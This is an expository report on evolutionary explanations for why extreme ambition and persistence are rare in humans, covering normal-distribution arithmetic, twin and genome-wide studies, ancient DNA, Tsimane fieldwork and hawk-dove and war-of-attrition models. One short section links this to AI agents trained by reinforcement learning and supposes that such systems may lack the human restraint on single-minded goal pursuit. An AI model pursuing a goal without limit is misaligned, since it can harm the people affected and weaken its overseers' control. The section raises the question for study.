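# Evolutionary explanations for why extreme ambition and persistence are rare

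## What is rare, and what needs explaining

Most people want several things at once, such as decent work, a family and some rest, and they scale back or drop a plan when it demands too much. A few spend decades on one large goal, such as building a company, winning a throne or proving a theorem, and let nearly everything else go. Evolutionary biologists and psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that could keep such people rare: harmful mutations, rivals who unite against anyone who rises too fast, short lives and the demands of raising children, environments that change too often to reward one fixed strategy, and the losses suffered by people who cannot quit. Researchers can test these ideas against genetic data, family sizes and breeding experiments with animals. Before that, it helps to know exactly what is rare, and how rare it would be without any special mechanism.

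### Ambition, persistence and single-mindedness

In this report, ambition means wanting large, distant or hard-won outcomes such as rank, wealth, influence or achievement. Persistence means continuing to pursue a goal despite setbacks, delays or increasing demands. A person can easily have one without the other. Someone might dream of high office but give up after losing one election, while someone else might practise the same trade for forty years without ever wishing to rise in it. Drive means ambition and persistence together. Single-mindedness means giving one goal most of one's time and resources and neglecting the alternatives. A surgeon who also runs marathons and raises four children may have plenty of drive but little single-mindedness.

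Psychologists mostly measure these traits with questionnaires. An achievement-striving scale asks people how well certain statements describe them, such as that they work hard or set themselves high standards. *The number of exceptional people* (Gignac, 2025) lists achievement striving as a facet of conscientiousness, the broad personality trait that also includes orderliness, self-discipline and dependability. Other questionnaires ask people to rate the importance of life goals such as getting rich, gaining influence or raising a family. Those ratings come closer to ambition as defined above, but they do not show whether people act on their goals.

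In the best-known long-run study of ambition, published in 2012, the organizational psychologists Timothy Judge and John Kammeyer-Mueller analysed seven decades of records on 717 people. The psychologist Lewis Terman had recruited them in California as children with very high measured intelligence. The more ambitious among them tended to be more conscientious and extraverted, and to have parents in prestigious occupations. They went on to get more education, more prestigious jobs and higher incomes. Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller defined ambition as a persistent, general striving for success, so in this report's terms they studied drive. Because Terman chose the children for their test scores, the study is informative about what ambition leads to but nearly useless for estimating how common it is.

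More fundamentally, questionnaires cannot show how many people are extremely driven until someone picks a cut-off. Researchers usually express a score as a distance from the average in standard deviations, a measure of spread. (In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average.) Such a score ranks people against each other and has no natural zero. A scale from one to five also cannot distinguish a hard-working person from one who sleeps in the laboratory, since both will tick five.

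### How many people want without limit

Money comes in units, so people can say how much of it they want. *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that in 2022 the psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno published research on nearly 8,000 people in 33 countries, about 2,000 of them in a first study. Respondents imagined their "absolutely ideal life" and said how much money they would want in it. *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) explains that they answered by choosing a prize in an imaginary lottery. Prizes ranged from US$10,000 to US$100 billion, and the researchers treated choosing the largest as the sign of unlimited wants.

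Only a minority in any country chose the US$100 billion, from 8% to 39%, according to CORDIS's *So you want to be very rich*, a summary from the European Union's research news service. In CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain later put the overall share at less than a quarter. Cosmos' *Who wants to be a billionaire* reported that in 86% of the countries most people thought US$10 million or less would be enough, and that in some the typical ideal was as low as US$1 million. People with unlimited wants were more often young and more often lived in cities, and they valued success, power and independence more. They were also more common in countries that accept inequality more readily and in countries with a stronger emphasis on the group, though the University of Exeter noted China as an exception when it announced the study.

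With 8,000 people across 33 countries, the average national sample is about 240, so a typical country's figure has a sampling error of roughly five percentage points either way. This error explains some of the gap between 8% and 39%, but far from all of it.

These numbers are weaker evidence about drive than the headlines suggested. Even the lowest national figure, one person in twelve, is far too high to explain why lifelong single-minded pursuit is so unusual. Respondents who ask for US$100 billion give up no evenings, friendships or safer careers by doing so, and may intend to give most of the money away. The question also misses ambitions that money can't buy. A mathematician set on solving one famous problem, for example, might well settle for US$1 million. Even US$10 million, the "limited" answer, is more than nearly anyone will ever own. Very large wants are therefore a minority taste,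 but they are not rare. Few people combine such a want with decades of effort and the neglect of other goods, though no survey of comparable size appears to have counted them.

One objection from economics is that wants are insatiable. Textbooks commonly assume that wants are unlimited, which can be read to mean that new wants replace old ones as income rises. A person content with US$1 million today would then ask for US$10 million after receiving the first million. A single lottery question cannot rule this out. *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, by the psychologists Bain and Bongiorno, examines a representative American dataset of 11,865 people interviewed several times over 16 years. Earlier work had used selected parts of the data to support insatiability, but the full dataset led Bain and Bongiorno to dispute it. In Bain's account, published by CUSP, reviewers argued that insatiability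 is a founding principle of economics and that overturning it takes very strong evidence. Bain replied that the reviewers had never produced the evidence for it. This is only Bain's side of the dispute, and the follow-up study was published as a research report, not in a journal. The 2022 finding that most people name a finite sum when they could name any does not depend on how this dispute is resolved.

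### What the bell curve predicts

Suppose that nothing special holds drive down. How rare would extreme drive be?

Many human traits roughly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that results when many small, independent influences add up. In a normal distribution, 2.28% of people are more than two standard deviations above the average, and 0.13%, about one in 740, are more than three above. For example, nobody looks for a special evolutionary reason why few American men are taller than about 198 cm. That height is three standard deviations above average, based on the mean of 175.7 cm and standard deviation of 7.5 cm that Gignac quotes.

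Devoting a life to one large goal probably takes more than one unusual trait. If ambition and persistence were uncorrelated, only 0.052% of people (0.0228 × 0.0228), or about one in 1,900, would be more than two standard deviations above average in both. But traits are seldom fully independent, and very ambitious people are probably more persistent than most. If the correlation were 0.5, people that far above average in ambition would average about 2.37 standard deviations above the mean in ambition and 1.19 in persistence. About 18% of them would also be more than two standard deviations above average in persistence, compared with 2.28% of the whole population. The joint share would then be 0.405%, or one person in 247, which is nearly eight times the share with no correlation but still well under 1%.

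Each further requirement reduces the number of people who qualify. Gignac simulated 20 million people with realistic correlations between intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. The strongest correlation, between conscientiousness and emotional stability, was 0.42. About 85 people per million scored more than two standard deviations above the mean on all three traits, and only one of the 20 million exceeded three standard deviations on all of them.

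| Requirement | Share of people | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, above 2 standard deviations | 2.28% | 44 |
| One trait, above 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 740 |
| Two uncorrelated traits, both above 2 | 0.052% | 1,900 |
| Two traits with a correlation of 0.5, both above 2 | 0.405% | 247 |
| Three uncorrelated traits, all above 2 | 0.0012% | 85,000 |
| Gignac's three traits, all above 2 | 0.0085% | 12,000 |

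Gignac's traits are not ambition and persistence, but they overlap with them, because achievement striving is part of conscientiousness and anxious people abandon goals more easily. Extreme ambition and persistence likewise need no special cause to be rare, since any trait that varies in this way has few people at its extremes. Any way of life that requires several such extremes at once will be rarer still.

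This is a null explanation that any more elaborate account must improve on. Real distributions only approximate the bell curve, and the fit is usually worst at the extremes, which are what matter here. A larger limit is that the curve can explain why few people are far more driven than average, but not why the average is no higher. If the average person worked eighty hours a week on a single project, 0.13% of people would still be at least three standard deviations above the average.

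### Three questions that remain

Fix a level of drive in absolute terms, say the level that one person in 740 now exceeds. How many people exceed it depends on the average and the spread of the population. Raise the average by one standard deviation and the share goes from 0.13% to 2.28%, a seventeenfold increase. Keep the average where it is and make the spread half as large again, and the result is the same. That leaves three things to explain:

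1. Why is the average level of drive not higher?
2. Why do people still differ in it, if one level was best for survival and reproduction?
3. Why has the upper tail not filled over the generations, if driven people gained by their drive?

All three are about natural selection, which is described in terms of fitness, an individual's expected contribution of descendants to later generations. Health, wealth and fame count only so far as they lead to descendants, so a magnate with no children may have done poorly by this measure.

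Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is statistically due to genetic differences. Twin studies put it at very roughly 0.4 for many personality traits. This figure describes variation across a population, so it does not mean that 40% of one person's ambition comes from genes, and it can change when the surroundings change. A trait can depend on genes and still have low heritability. For example, genes build legs, but most of the variation in the number of legs people have comes from accidents, so the heritability of that number is close to zero.

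A polygenic trait is influenced by very many genetic variants, each with a small effect. Suppose drive depended on a thousand coin flips, with each head standing for a variant that adds a little drive. The average person would get 500 heads, with a standard deviation of about 16, so someone with 548 would be three standard deviations above average. Nobody alive would have 700. But every one of those drive-raising variants exists somewhere in the population, and if selection made them more common generation after generation, the average itself could move past today's extremes.

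Biologists classify selection by its effect on such a trait. In directional selection, more of the trait (or less of it) always brings higher fitness, so the average shifts. In stabilizing selection, an intermediate value has the highest fitness, so selection acts against both extremes and the average stays the same. That would answer the first question, but it makes the second harder, because stabilizing selection also tends to reduce genetic variation. Two processes can maintain variation. In mutation-selection balance, new harmful mutations arise as fast as selection removes old ones. In balancing selection, selection itself preserves several variants because none is best everywhere or always. This can happen through negative frequency dependence, where a strategy's fitness benefit falls as more individuals adopt it, as might happen to would-be chiefs in a village that can have only one.

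A formula from animal breeding helps with the third question. Breeders predict the change in a trait's average over one generation by multiplying its heritability by the selection differential, which is the gap between the average parent (counted once per child) and the average member of the population. Suppose that the gap for drive were a tenth of a standard deviation and the heritability 0.4. The average would then rise by 0.04 standard deviations per generation, and by a full standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 700 years. A rise of that size is enough for the seventeenfold increase above, and humans have existed for hundreds of 700-year periods. If no such rise occurred, either drive has not brought a steady net advantage in descendants or something has blocked the response to selection. But the average may have risen for a long time and levelled off before anyone could measure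 it, and this is hard to rule out.

### Why the answer matters for AI

These questions now have a second use, because engineers are building software agents that pursue goals over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, outlines how developers make them. The core of an agent is a neural network, a large mesh of simple processing units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between these units, which are called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next piece of text, and an algorithm changes the weights to reduce the errors. Later, developers use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a higher score more likely. The score may reflect human preferences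 between answers, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly or a mathematical answer is right. Developers then connect the model to tools such as a web browser and a memory store, so that it can plan and act on a goal that a user has set.

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection in that both make some behaviours more common based on their results. But the two processes differ in what they reward and penalize, over what period, and in what environment. The bell curve also does not apply to AI models in a simple way, because a developer can run many copies of one trained model, so an unusual model need not stay rare.

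Strong drive may be rare among humans because it puts any agent at a disadvantage, or because of how biological selection works. If the disadvantage is general, training that rewards good use of limited resources should tend to limit drive in AI systems too. If the rarity comes from conditions peculiar to living things, AI systems may lack that restraint. The answer can differ by mechanism. A man who tries to seize power in a small band risks being killed, which could also end his line of descent, and this risk has no obvious counterpart in a training run. But an hour spent on a hopeless task is lost to any person or machine with limited time.

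## Why heritable differences in drive persist

People differ in drive partly for genetic reasons, even though selection for any single best level should have removed most of the genetic differences. *Individual differences as the output of evolved calibration mechanisms* (Zietsch, 2015) cites a meta-analysis of temperament and personality covering 630,304 pairs of twins. The correlation was 0.47 for identical twins and 0.23 for non-identical twins. Identical twins are about twice as similar genetically, so the gap points to a heritability of about 0.47. Most of the genetic evidence concerns broad traits like these, so conscientiousness has to serve as a proxy for persistence, and extraversion, which includes assertiveness, as a proxy for part of ambition.

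### The case that the differences are noise

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in their 1990 paper *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* that heritable differences in personality are mostly noise. They reasoned that a complex mechanism, such as an eye or a brain system that weighs effort against reward, needs many genes whose products fit together, but sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If a mechanism for relentless striving needed particular variants of 20 genes, and half the population carried each variant, only about one person in a million would carry all 20, and most of that person's children would lose the set. Selection can therefore build a complex mechanism only from genes that nearly everyone has. Minor heritable differences can still persist, because some variants only slightly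 alter a working mechanism and do too little harm for selection to remove them.

Tooby and Cosmides allowed for exceptions. Parasites adapt to common body chemistry, so an unusual chemistry protects against them. Selection for chemical variety could then disturb personality as a side effect. A single gene can also switch between two complete designs, as with male and female bodies.

This argument is strong against the idea that great strivers have a mental organ that other people lack, but weaker against differences of degree. People could share the same mechanism for drive but inherit different settings of it, and those settings could have a large effect on survival and reproduction.

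### Three explanations and what they predict

Genetic "noise" can mean variants that have no effect on fitness or mildly harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed. Penke, Denissen and Miller (2007) treated the first (neutrality) and the second (mutation-selection balance) as separate explanations and compared both with balancing selection. They replied to 22 commentaries on their paper in *Evolution, Genes, and Inter-disciplinary Personality Research*.

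Under neutrality, variants become more or less common by chance, because some people happen to have more children than others. Penke and colleagues quote a calculation that, in human populations of typical ancestral size, selection outweighs chance once a fitness difference exceeds about 0.003%. A neutral trait's correlation with fitness could then be no larger than 0.0055. Because studies of personality and fertility have found far larger correlations, they conclude that neutrality is implausible. Ordinary studies can refute neutrality in this way, but they can hardly confirm it, because detecting a correlation of 0.0055 would require roughly 130,000 people. The evidence against neutrality comes mostly from modern families, whose circumstances differ from those in which most selection took place.

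Mutation-selection balance is most plausible for traits that depend on a large part of the genome, because more new mutations can affect them. Penke and colleagues predicted that many loci (places in the genome where people differ) would each have a small effect on such a trait. People who carry more of the harmful mutations should have lower fitness.

One prediction is that if balancing selection maintains differences in a trait, they should come from a few genetic loci of medium effect, because selection can preserve a variant only if it makes a noticeable difference to its carriers. The trait would have no fixed relation to fitness, since its effects would be helpful in some settings and harmful in others. For example, would-be leaders might prosper only while they are few, or bold animals might do well only in lean years.

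| | Neutrality | Mutation-selection balance | Balancing selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loci involved | No particular number | Many | Few |
| Effect of each | No particular size | Small | Medium |
| Relation to fitness | None | Fitness falls as harmful mutations accumulate | Varies with surroundings or with how common the trait is |
| Effect of inbreeding | None | Shifts the trait | Usually none |

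Inbreeding can help distinguish mutation-selection balance from balancing selection. Many harmful mutations are recessive, so they do damage only in people who inherit two copies, and children of related parents more often inherit the same mutation from both sides. A trait under mutation-selection balance should therefore shift in inbred people. A trait under balancing selection should shift only if carrying two different versions of a gene is best, which Penke and colleagues consider rare and unstable. In 2007, they concluded that mutation-selection balance explained differences in intelligence and that balancing selection explained differences in personality.

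### What it costs to be far from the best level

Mutation-selection balance can make extreme drive rare in two ways. If more drive always improves fitness and mutations mostly reduce drive, extremely driven people are those who happen to carry few harmful mutations. If an intermediate level is best for fitness, mutations push people both above and below it, and extreme drive is one of the harmful results.

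Geneticists commonly describe stabilizing selection by a bell-shaped fitness curve:

w(z) = exp(−(z − θ)² / 2ω²)

Here z is a person's level of the trait, θ is the best level, and w is fitness as a fraction of the fitness of someone at θ. A larger ω² makes the curve wider and selection weaker. No one seems to have measured ω² for drive, but modellers often assume a value about 20 times the trait's variance (the square of its standard deviation). At that value, someone one standard deviation from the best level has a fitness of exp(−1/40), or 0.975, a loss of about 2.5%. The loss is 9.5% at two standard deviations and 20% at three, so a driven person of the one-in-740 kind would be expected to leave four descendants for every five left by someone at the best level.

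Such weak selection can still keep the population's average drive near θ. If the average has drifted away from θ and heritability is 0.4, selection closes about 1.9% of the gap each generation and half of it in 36 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. Once the average reaches θ, very driven and very idle people have equally reduced fitness, so drive has no linear correlation with fitness. A researcher who checked only for such a correlation would wrongly conclude that the trait was neutral.

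The formula assumes that an intermediate level of drive is best but doesn't explain why. The reason would have to be the downsides of striving, such as making enemies, missing years with one's children or wasting effort.

### Inbreeding and the search for common variants

Karin Verweij and colleagues carried out the inbreeding test on people in 2012, in *Maintenance of genetic variation in human personality*. They had genetic data on more than 8,000 people who had filled in a questionnaire by the psychiatrist Robert Cloninger, which covers four dimensions of temperament: novelty seeking, harm avoidance, reward dependence and persistence. Even when a person's parents aren't closely related, distant shared ancestry leaves stretches of the genome in which the person's two copies match. The researchers measured how much of each genome these stretches made up.

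More inbred people had less socially desirable scores on three of the four dimensions. Common variants, which a sizeable part of the population carries, explained an average of only 7.2% of the differences between people. Verweij and colleagues inferred that most of the heritable variation comes from rare variants, or from variants that modify each other's effects. Selection keeps harmful variants rare, so they took both results as evidence for mutation-selection balance.

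The twin figures favour rare variants over interactions. If interactions were important, identical twins should be more than twice as similar as non-identical twins, and 0.47 is almost exactly twice 0.23. (A shared family environment could hide some interaction, since it makes both kinds of twins more alike.)

The inbreeding result is harder to interpret because people do not choose partners at random. This problem came up in 2007, when two commentators on Penke and colleagues' work compared people whose parents came from the same region with people whose parents came from different regions. Children of same-region couples scored lower on sensation seeking and openness to experience but did not differ in conscientiousness. Inbreeding might explain the lower scores, but adventurous people are also more likely to move away and marry someone from another region, and their children may inherit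 the adventurousness. Matching stretches of DNA give a much better estimate of inbreeding than the distance between parents' birthplaces, but using them does not remove the influence of partner choice.

By the standard that Penke and colleagues set in 2007, Verweij's result counts against balancing selection. However, Penke and Jokela (2016) still favoured it after reviewing newer genetic and fertility data in *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*. They judged that most personality traits are neither neutral nor under consistent directional or stabilizing selection. They added that people seek out, build and adapt to surroundings that suit them, which would help different personalities do about equally well.

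The case that selection actively preserves variation in personality depends heavily on the lack of a consistent relation between personality and fitness, which is weak evidence. Weak stabilizing selection also produces little or no linear correlation between a trait and fitness. If the best level of a trait has changed in recent centuries, the correlation will change sign from one population to the next, even if nothing is actively preserving the variation.

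### Thousands of variants with tiny effects

A far larger genetic study allows a direct check of the predictions about loci. Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues combined 46 groups of participants to look for variants associated with five broad personality traits. They released a preprint, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, in May 2025, and *Nature* published the final version, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality*, in September 2026.

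The method is a genome-wide association study, in which researchers test at millions of places in the genome whether people with one variant score higher on a questionnaire than people with the other. Because they run so many tests, they accept only results that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tries. The published study lists 1,260 such variants across the five traits. Together, common variants explained 4.8% to 9.3% of the differences between people in each trait.

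The preprint links 131 variants to conscientiousness using data from 641,167 people, whereas the most recent earlier study had found three. Common variants explained 7.1% of the differences in conscientiousness, or an estimated 11.0% after correcting for questionnaire error. Verweij's average was 7.2%, from about one-eightieth as many people and a different questionnaire, so the low figure looks reliable. It is far below the heritability that twin studies suggest. Rare variants may explain much of the gap, as expected under mutation-selection balance, but a study of common variants cannot test this.

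Family background can create false associations in such studies, because parents provide both their children's genes and their home environment. Schwaba and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis within families, using about 50,000 people, and found little sign of this problem. The within-family and population results had an average genetic correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean identical genetic effects.

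Single variants have tiny effects. Among the variants linked to extraversion, the median effect was 0.009 standard deviations per copy, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 50.35th. Such a variant explains at most 0.004% of the differences between people. Schwaba and colleagues estimated from the overall pattern that an average of about 16,000 independent common variants contribute to each trait. They found conscientiousness at least as polygenic as 31 of the 32 traits in an earlier comparison, which included schizophrenia liability.

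This fits poorly with the prediction of a few loci of medium effect. Twenty common variants that each explained a third of one percent of the variance would account for nearly all of the 7.1%, and they would have been easy to detect in a sample of 640,000. The prediction failed for all five traits, including conscientiousness.

Schwaba and colleagues also report more direct signs of selection. The variants tend to lie in genes that are active in nerve cells and rarely found broken in living people, presumably because people with broken copies are less likely to survive or have children. They infer that selection acts against variants that influence personality, which they say appears inconsistent with balancing selection. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because such a gene may affect brain growth, sleep and the risk of epilepsy as well as diligence, and its broken copies may be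 rare for reasons unrelated to diligence.

The fitness formula shows why so many small variants can survive. Take a variant that moves its carriers 0.009 standard deviations away from the best level. With ω² at 20, and with carriers differing in everything else as people do, its average cost is 0.009² divided by 42, or about two parts in a million. The threshold below which chance outweighs selection was 0.003%, or thirty parts in a million. The variant is therefore effectively neutral, even though a person three standard deviations from the best level loses a fifth of their fitness. Tooby and Cosmides could thus be nearly right about single variants and wrong about the trait. (Selection through a variant's other effects could still be much stronger.)

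The same calculation weakens the case for balancing selection. If people far from the average had higher fitness, and selection were as strong as before, a typical variant would gain an advantage of about two parts in a million, too little to keep it from being lost by chance. Limits on the number of leaders would not protect it either, because any mix of thousands of variants can give a village the right number of would-be chiefs. Sorting of the kind that Penke and Jokela describe might protect variants better, if people settled where their particular variants raised their fitness, but no one appears to have shown this for drive.

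The best-supported explanation so far for why people still differ in drive is that new mutations keep arising across a very large number of genes, and selection against most of them is too weak to remove them as fast as they appear. These differences would persist in much the same way even if selection did not favour moderate drive, so whether it does is a separate question.

### What ancient DNA adds

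Modern genomes provide only indirect evidence about past selection, but DNA from old skeletons lets researchers track how common variants were over time. Akbari, Perry and colleagues, in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026), analysed 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the neighbouring Near East who lived over a span of 18,000 years. Variants also spread when populations migrate and mix, so the researchers first used the genetic similarity between individuals to predict how common each variant should be. They then tested whether the date at which people lived improved the prediction, because a consistent trend over time, beyond what ancestry explains, indicates directional selection.

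Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome with more than a 99% probability of such selection. Variants associated with blood, immunity and inflammation were over-represented among selected variants by a factor of about 5.7. The factor was 1.23 for behavioural traits (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.46) and 0.99 for mental and psychiatric traits. A factor of one means no over-representation, so they detected none in either of these two groups.

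That null result does not rule out selection on behaviour. In the case from the start of the inquiry, parents exceed the population's average drive by a tenth of a standard deviation. A variant that raises drive by 0.009 standard deviations would have an advantage of only 0.09% per generation. In 25 generations it would rise from 50% of the population's gene copies to about 50.6%. Changes this small in thousands of variants would together raise average drive by a standard deviation. The smallest advantage among the selected variants outside the immune region was 0.43%, so the search could easily have missed every variant involved.

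Adding up the effects of many variants gives a more sensitive test. Akbari and colleagues did this for variants that together predict complex traits today, and found that some of the combined scores changed by about one standard deviation over the past ten thousand years. Predicted body fat and schizophrenia risk fell, while predicted cognitive performance rose. Directional selection on complex traits, including some that involve the brain, therefore seems to have occurred in recent prehistory, but it was slow. One standard deviation over about 360 generations is less than 0.003 standard deviations per generation, compared with 0.04 in the example. If people with more drive had kept even the modest advantage in that example for ten thousand years, with heritability unchanged, average drive would have risen by about 14 standard deviations.

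Applying this to drive requires caution. Akbari and colleagues warn that the effects of these variants were measured in industrialized societies, and that it is unclear how they relate to what was useful in the past. A variant that helps a student finish a degree today may have spread among Bronze Age farmers because it affected immunity or growth. The DNA also comes from one part of the world and mostly from the last few per cent of human history.

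### Drive that adjusts to strength and skill

Another view is that drive runs in families without there being many genes "for" it. People may adjust their ambitions to what they can achieve. If strong boys learn early that others give way to them, they may grow up more assertive, and if strength is heritable, assertiveness will look heritable too. Researchers call this reactive heritability, an idea that also goes back to Tooby and Cosmides.

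Such an adjustment would change what the breeder's equation predicts. A would-be leader needs to be stronger or more skilled than the neighbours. Selection could make everyone stronger over many generations, but the average person would still have no advantage over the neighbours and so no more reason to seek power. Drive could then be heritable and greatly benefit those who have it without becoming more common.

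In *Adaptive personality calibration in a human society*, von Rueden, Lukaszewski and Gurven (2015) tested the idea among the Tsimane, who fish, hunt and grow crops in the Bolivian Amazon. The Tsimane live in about 95 villages of 30 to 700 people, where nobody has the power to coerce the others. Earlier research had found that their personalities vary mainly along two dimensions. One is prosocial leadership orientation, a blend of sociability, warmth and the pursuit of leadership. The other is industriousness, which covers diligent work and meeting goals and is closer to persistence.

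Von Rueden and colleagues reasoned that strong or knowledgeable people gain more from seeking leadership because others value them as partners, they win status more readily, and they are less likely to be exploited or to waste effort on a failed bid. The researchers measured physical strength and used schooling as an indicator of locally valued knowledge, since only about 45% of adults had completed even one year. People who were stronger or had more schooling scored higher on leadership orientation. Using family trees, the researchers also found that strength and schooling each accounted for part of the heritable differences in leadership orientation.

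The result is valuable because few studies have tested theories of this kind outside industrial societies. But the direction of causation is uncertain, especially for schooling. Von Rueden and colleagues point out that school is a social place, so sociable children may be more likely to enrol and stay. The finding also concerns cooperative leadership, in a setting where people who give nothing back lose support. A man who neglects his family and neighbours for a single goal might well score low.

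Zietsch doubts that evolved adjustment to traits such as strength and attractiveness explains much of human personality. In a study of 1,659 twins, extraversion did not correlate with height, body mass index or intelligence, though the theory implies that tall, attractive or clever people should be more outgoing. Genetic differences in facial attractiveness did not explain a significant part of the differences in extraversion either. Ordinary learning could produce the correlations with strength that do appear. People repeat what has worked for them, so a strong man may become assertive without any evolved mechanism that adjusts ambition to strength.

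Zietsch's most general objection is that explaining differences in drive by differences in strength leaves the genetic differences in strength unexplained. Supporters of calibration answer that strength depends on so many genes that new mutations keep introducing variation. Zietsch replies that this applies at least as well to personality, since 84% of human genes are active in the brain. It also matters how closely strength and drive are correlated. A correlation of 0.2, for instance, would account for only 4% of the differences in drive.

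The Tsimane findings are still compatible with a little adjustment on top of a lot of mutational variation. To show that selection produced the adjustment, researchers would need evidence that seeking leadership raises the fitness of strong people and lowers that of weak people. Zietsch found no such evidence for extraversion and suggested that the reverse could be true, since an unattractive man may need to be outgoing more than a handsome man does.

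## Rivals, leaders and coalitions against the ambitious

Genetic studies have found little evidence for balancing selection on personality, but social life offers an obvious mechanism, since would-be leaders may do well only while they are rare. Biologists have studied this kind of negative frequency dependence with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

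### Hawks, doves and retaliators

The simplest case is the hawk-dove game. Two animals of the same species meet over a prize that adds V to the winner's fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which costs it C. A dove only makes threats, and retreats if the other attacks. Two hawks each have an even chance of the prize or the injury, so a hawk averages (V − C)/2 against another hawk. Two doves each have an even chance of the prize, and neither gets hurt. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 10, the average payoffs are:

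| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −4 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If hawks make up a share p of the population, a hawk averages 2 − 6p per contest and a dove 1 − p. When 10% are hawks, hawks average 1.4 and doves 0.9, so hawks leave more offspring and spread. When half are hawks, hawks average −1 and doves 0.5, so hawks decline. The payoffs are equal at 20% hawks, which is V/C, and the population returns to this share after a disturbance. At this share, everyone averages 0.8, less than the 1 they would get if all were doves.

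The harm from losing fights can therefore keep aggressive competitors in a minority, but extreme drive is far rarer than one in five. For hawks to be one in 740, the harm from losing a fight would have to be 740 times the value of the prize. Group size raises another problem. In *Specialised minds*, Hunt and Jaeggi (2022) argue that selection is very unlikely to have maintained a specialized type too rare to appear in most ancestral groups. By this standard, they consider attention-deficit-hyperactivity disorder common enough for such an explanation, and chronic, highly debilitating schizophrenia too rare. A camp of 30 people would have had about a 4% chance of including anyone with a one-in-740 trait, and a community of 150 about 18%. Most groups would therefore have had no one in the role, but if a role is most beneficial when few people fill it, it should not stay vacant.

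Real animals also have more than two options. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973), an early and influential use of such games, simulated thousands of contests among five strategies. Each move was either conventional or dangerous, and every dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Animals gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury. "Hawks" made only dangerous moves. "Mice" never made them and fled from any opponent that did. "Retaliators" fought conventionally until the opponent attacked, and then hit back.

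In Maynard Smith and Price's model, a hawk among mice averaged 80 points and a mouse 29. If these were the only two strategies, hawks would settle at about 57% of the population. But among retaliators, a hawk averaged −18.1 and a retaliator 29. Maynard Smith and Price expected retaliators, or a close variant, to take over, with mutation keeping the other strategies at a low frequency. Behaving like a hawk therefore lowers fitness once others hit back, and mutation-selection balance explains the few who still do it. This fits the genetic evidence on personality better than the idea that selection maintains a stable share of hawks.

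Maynard Smith and Price found that unrestrained fighting becomes the best strategy if an animal that retreats unhurt loses as much as one that is seriously injured. That would be true of an animal whose entire reproductive success depends on a single battle, whereas an animal with many later chances to reproduce should be cautious.

Frequency dependence occurs in mammals. In *Frequency and Density-Dependent Selection on Life-History Strategies*, Mappes, Koivula and colleagues (2008) released 72 female bank voles and their newborn young into 13 outdoor enclosures. Some females came from lines bred for large litters and others from lines bred for small ones, and each type was common in some enclosures and rare in others. Where large-litter females were rare, 6 of 9 survived to the end of the season, compared with 4 of 21 where they were common. They also raised the most young when they were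 rare in crowded enclosures, perhaps because they could take territory from small-litter females but not from each other. Small-litter females raised about as many young whether they were rare or common. The samples are small, and litter size is very different from ambition.

### The war of attrition

In many contests, no one is injured and whoever stays longer wins. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, analysed these contests, now called wars of attrition. Two contestants compete for a prize worth V, and each chooses only how long to stay. Both lose 1 per unit of time until one leaves and the other takes the prize.

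No fixed waiting time is stable. Suppose the prize is worth ten hours of effort and everyone will wait four. Each contestant wins half the time, for an average of 5 − 4 = 1. Someone who waits a minute longer wins every time and gets almost 6, so longer waits spread. But once everyone waits six hours, the average is 5 − 6 = −1, and a contestant who leaves at once does better, with 0.

A mixture of waiting times can be stable if no choice does better than any other against it. Consider a contestant who has lasted until time x and could stay for a further short time dx. Staying costs dx. It wins the prize if the rival leaves during that time, and the chance of this is h·dx, where h is the rate at which remaining rivals leave. The expected gain, V·h·dx, equals the cost only if h = 1/V. This must be true at every moment, so rivals must drop out at a constant rate, as atoms do in radioactive decay.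 The share still waiting at time x is then exp(−x/V), and the distribution of waiting times is

p(x) = (1/V) exp(−x/V)

Contestants are prepared to wait for a time V on average, but half leave before 0.69V. About 37% wait longer than V, 5% longer than 3V, and 0.7% longer than 5V.

A mutant with any fixed waiting time m averages zero against the mixture, so it does no worse than the mixture while it is rare. To show that the mixture is stable, Maynard Smith therefore compared how the mixture and the mutant each do against the mutant. The mixture does better by 2V·exp(−m/V) − 3V/2 + m, which is positive for every m and never falls below about 0.19V. Bishop and Cannings extended the game to more general prizes and costs in 1978. They showed that exactly one strategy is evolutionarily stable under suitable conditions, according to *A dynamic programming approach to evolutionarily stable strategy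 theory* (Cannings and Gardiner, 2016).

V is the difference between winning and losing, so an average payoff of zero means only that contestants end up no better off than if they had given way at once. In Maynard Smith's example, two birds want the same territory. The loser nests in a worse place, and V is the number of young it loses as a result.

Someone prepared to wait 5V wins more than 99% of contests, but the waiting uses up the whole gain. If such people became common, they would often meet each other, and each would lose an average of 4.5V in those contests. Extreme persistence is rare in this model because it is beneficial only when rivals usually give up early. In the model, persistence and fitness are uncorrelated at equilibrium, as they are under stabilizing selection.

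The distribution's mean and standard deviation are both V, so three standard deviations above the mean is 4V. Its tail is thicker than a normal distribution's, and 1.8% of contestants wait at least that long, compared with 0.13% under a normal distribution. The war of attrition therefore explains why most contestants give up fairly early, but it predicts more extreme persisters than the null explanation does.

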